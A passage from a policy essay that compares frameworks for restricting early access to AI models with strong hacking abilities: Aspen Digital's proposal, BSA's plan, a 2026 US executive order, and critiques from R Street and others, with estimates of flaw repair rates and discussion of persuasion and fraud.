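Landolt and colleagues let the laboratory choose how long to delay release, but acknowledge that it may choose a shorter delay than society would want, because it bears the cost of waiting. Aspen Digital objects to letting developers choose the early users. Four employees of the American cable company Comcast wrote its framework, Responsible Advanced Access. They argue that no company knows all the technology that power grids, banks and telephone networks use, so developers will miss some organisations that need early access. They add that excluded organisations cannot tell whether they were left out because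 of risk or because they lacked connections, and that those with access gain an advantage over their competitors.

The framework takes most of its approach from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which has public rules for handling secret flaws. It also mentions the procedures governments use when their own agencies hold a secret flaw. In the United States, officials weigh the value of keeping such a flaw secret for intelligence work against the danger to everyone who uses the product. Aspen Digital borrows the idea of weighing competing interests without adopting any particular government procedure, and it wants public debate to settle the rules.

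The framework has five parts:

- **Eligibility.** Organisations qualify if their disruption would harm national security, the economy or public safety, or if their technology makes them especially likely to find something useful. The criteria and the application process are public.
- **Duties.** Participants keep the model secure, test in a structured way, share what they learn promptly and coordinate with others in their industry.
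- **Order of access.** Organisations join in phases, so that they can sort the findings and begin repairs before more people get the model.
- **Oversight.** An existing body brings the parties together. The candidates include a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, the federal agencies responsible for each industry, the industries' own coordinating councils, and the standards agency NIST.
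- **Rules of use.** Written terms define misuse, say who enforces the rules and set the penalties in advance.

Public criteria would be an improvement, because a rejected hospital could at least see why. But the framework leaves open the hardest decisions, which are how long early access should last, what should end it, and which of the possible overseers to choose. Aspen Digital sees no need for new licensing and believes the necessary authority already exists. Under that approach, nobody could make an unwilling developer take part.

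The authors also have an interest in the outcome. Comcast runs communications networks and would have a strong claim to early access under these criteria. Two of the four authors hold posts on the communications industry's coordinating council, which is one of the kinds of body they suggest as overseer.

*Cybersecurity Professionals First*, a plan from the software trade association BSA, fills some of the gaps. It proposes a partnership between government and industry that would announce how long early access should last, explain each refusal, and drop a model from the scheme once other models offer similar abilities. In the worked example, the last rule would end the restriction soon after week 8.

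### What the American government adopted

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and officials help choose those partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026) describes the original 90 days as time for both federal agencies and companies that run critical infrastructure.

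At a repair rate of 10 percent a week, about 640 of the 1,000 flaws would be left after 30 days and about 260 after 90. If only officials have the model during those 30 days, more than 640 would be left, because most of the people who repair software could not use the time.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised its tests of models' hacking abilities in August. It did not publish the framework for these reviews, and only the participating companies know the details, according to the AI Now Institute. Wilson Sonsini adds that a developer can hardly dispute a decision that the scheme covers its model, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard. The scheme places control outside the developer but lacks the public rules that Aspen Digital considers essential.

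### Persuasion and fraud

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) use "adaptation buffer" for the time gained by restricting a model. They expect such buffers to become useful against other dangers too, including biological weapons and persuasion. Evidence from biology partly supports this, since the makers of DNA-screening software patched their programs within weeks, but persuasion is a much harder case.

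Landolt and colleagues' game assumes that the new model helps the defender repair something. A model that writes convincing propaganda doesn't help a newspaper or an election office make anything comparable to a patch. They could use early access to study its output and train detectors, as OpenAI's partners did with GPT-2, but readers would remain about as easy to persuade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists media literacy programmes among the possible defences, but describes current efforts of this kind as "uneven and largely untested" and the detection of AI-written content as still immature. Until somebody measures an improvement, a cautious estimate of the repair rate is near zero. Withholding the model would still delay its effects, but people would be no better prepared when it was released.

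Fraud falls between the two. One could measure a repair rate for banks by counting those that still accept a voice as proof of identity, but giving banks early access to a voice-copying model would do little to raise that rate. Families who recognise one another by voice have no procedure to replace, so there is no repair rate to measure.

Aspen Digital's framework has a similar problem with persuasion. Its eligibility rule favours organisations that can find flaws and coordinate repairs, and it is unclear which organisations could do this for persuasion. Social media companies can remove accounts, but giving them a powerful persuasion tool before others would also be dangerous. Public criteria and written penalties would still be useful for any restricted model.

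### Whether early access favours large firms

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that tiered access amounts to picking winners. It points out that many of Glasswing's early partners were also among the first users of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. R Street would have the market determine who gets the best tools. In its example, a bank and an attacker have the same model, but the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code.

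This is a fair criticism of Landolt and colleagues, who assume that attackers and defenders using the same model are equally likely to find a flaw. But the bank's advantage disappears with open-source software, because attackers can read that code too. R Street replies that defenders can close a flaw permanently while attackers can only exploit it, but the flaw stays open until users install the patch.

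A public rule can still favour large firms. BSA's criteria, for example, include whether an applicant has the "scale, resources, governance, and operational maturity" to use the model well. BSA also wants the partnership to consider removing barriers such as cost, but a volunteer who maintains an important program alone would struggle to meet these criteria.

Including some large firms makes sense because, as Ee and Kraprayoon note, cloud companies and security contractors already protect many customers, so improving their tools helps organisations that could not use the model themselves. A water company may have nobody who can supervise a new AI tool, so access alone would do little for it. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install them. One American programme already spends more than $40 million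 on automated patching for hospitals.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) adds that leading companies have strong incentives to adopt such tools anyway, though they may not do so soon enough, and that less prepared operators of critical services need more help. A fair scheme could therefore admit large firms, because their repairs reach many people, but spend its public money on operators that would not get enough help from the market.

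### Whether outside control slows defenders

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order is the clearest evidence for this objection, because it cut off the defenders using Mythos 5. Later that month, Fortune reported that a new OpenAI model had also been held back from general release over concerns about its abilities. R Street argues that attackers keep working with open models while defenders wait for officials to decide.

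Delays also happen when developers control access themselves. Anthropic, for example, took six months to open a programme to which security professionals in general could apply. An outside body would lengthen the delays if organisations had to wait for its approval as well as the developer's, but it could save time if it approved each organisation once for every developer's models.

A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests measuring how long an authorised American defender waits for the best available tool. It would give such defenders unrestricted use and record everything they do. Wait time would work equally well as a measure for company and government programmes, and it should include foreign defenders, since much of the software Americans depend on has maintainers abroad. A scheme could also give officials a deadline for deciding on each application, like the deadlines software makers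 face.
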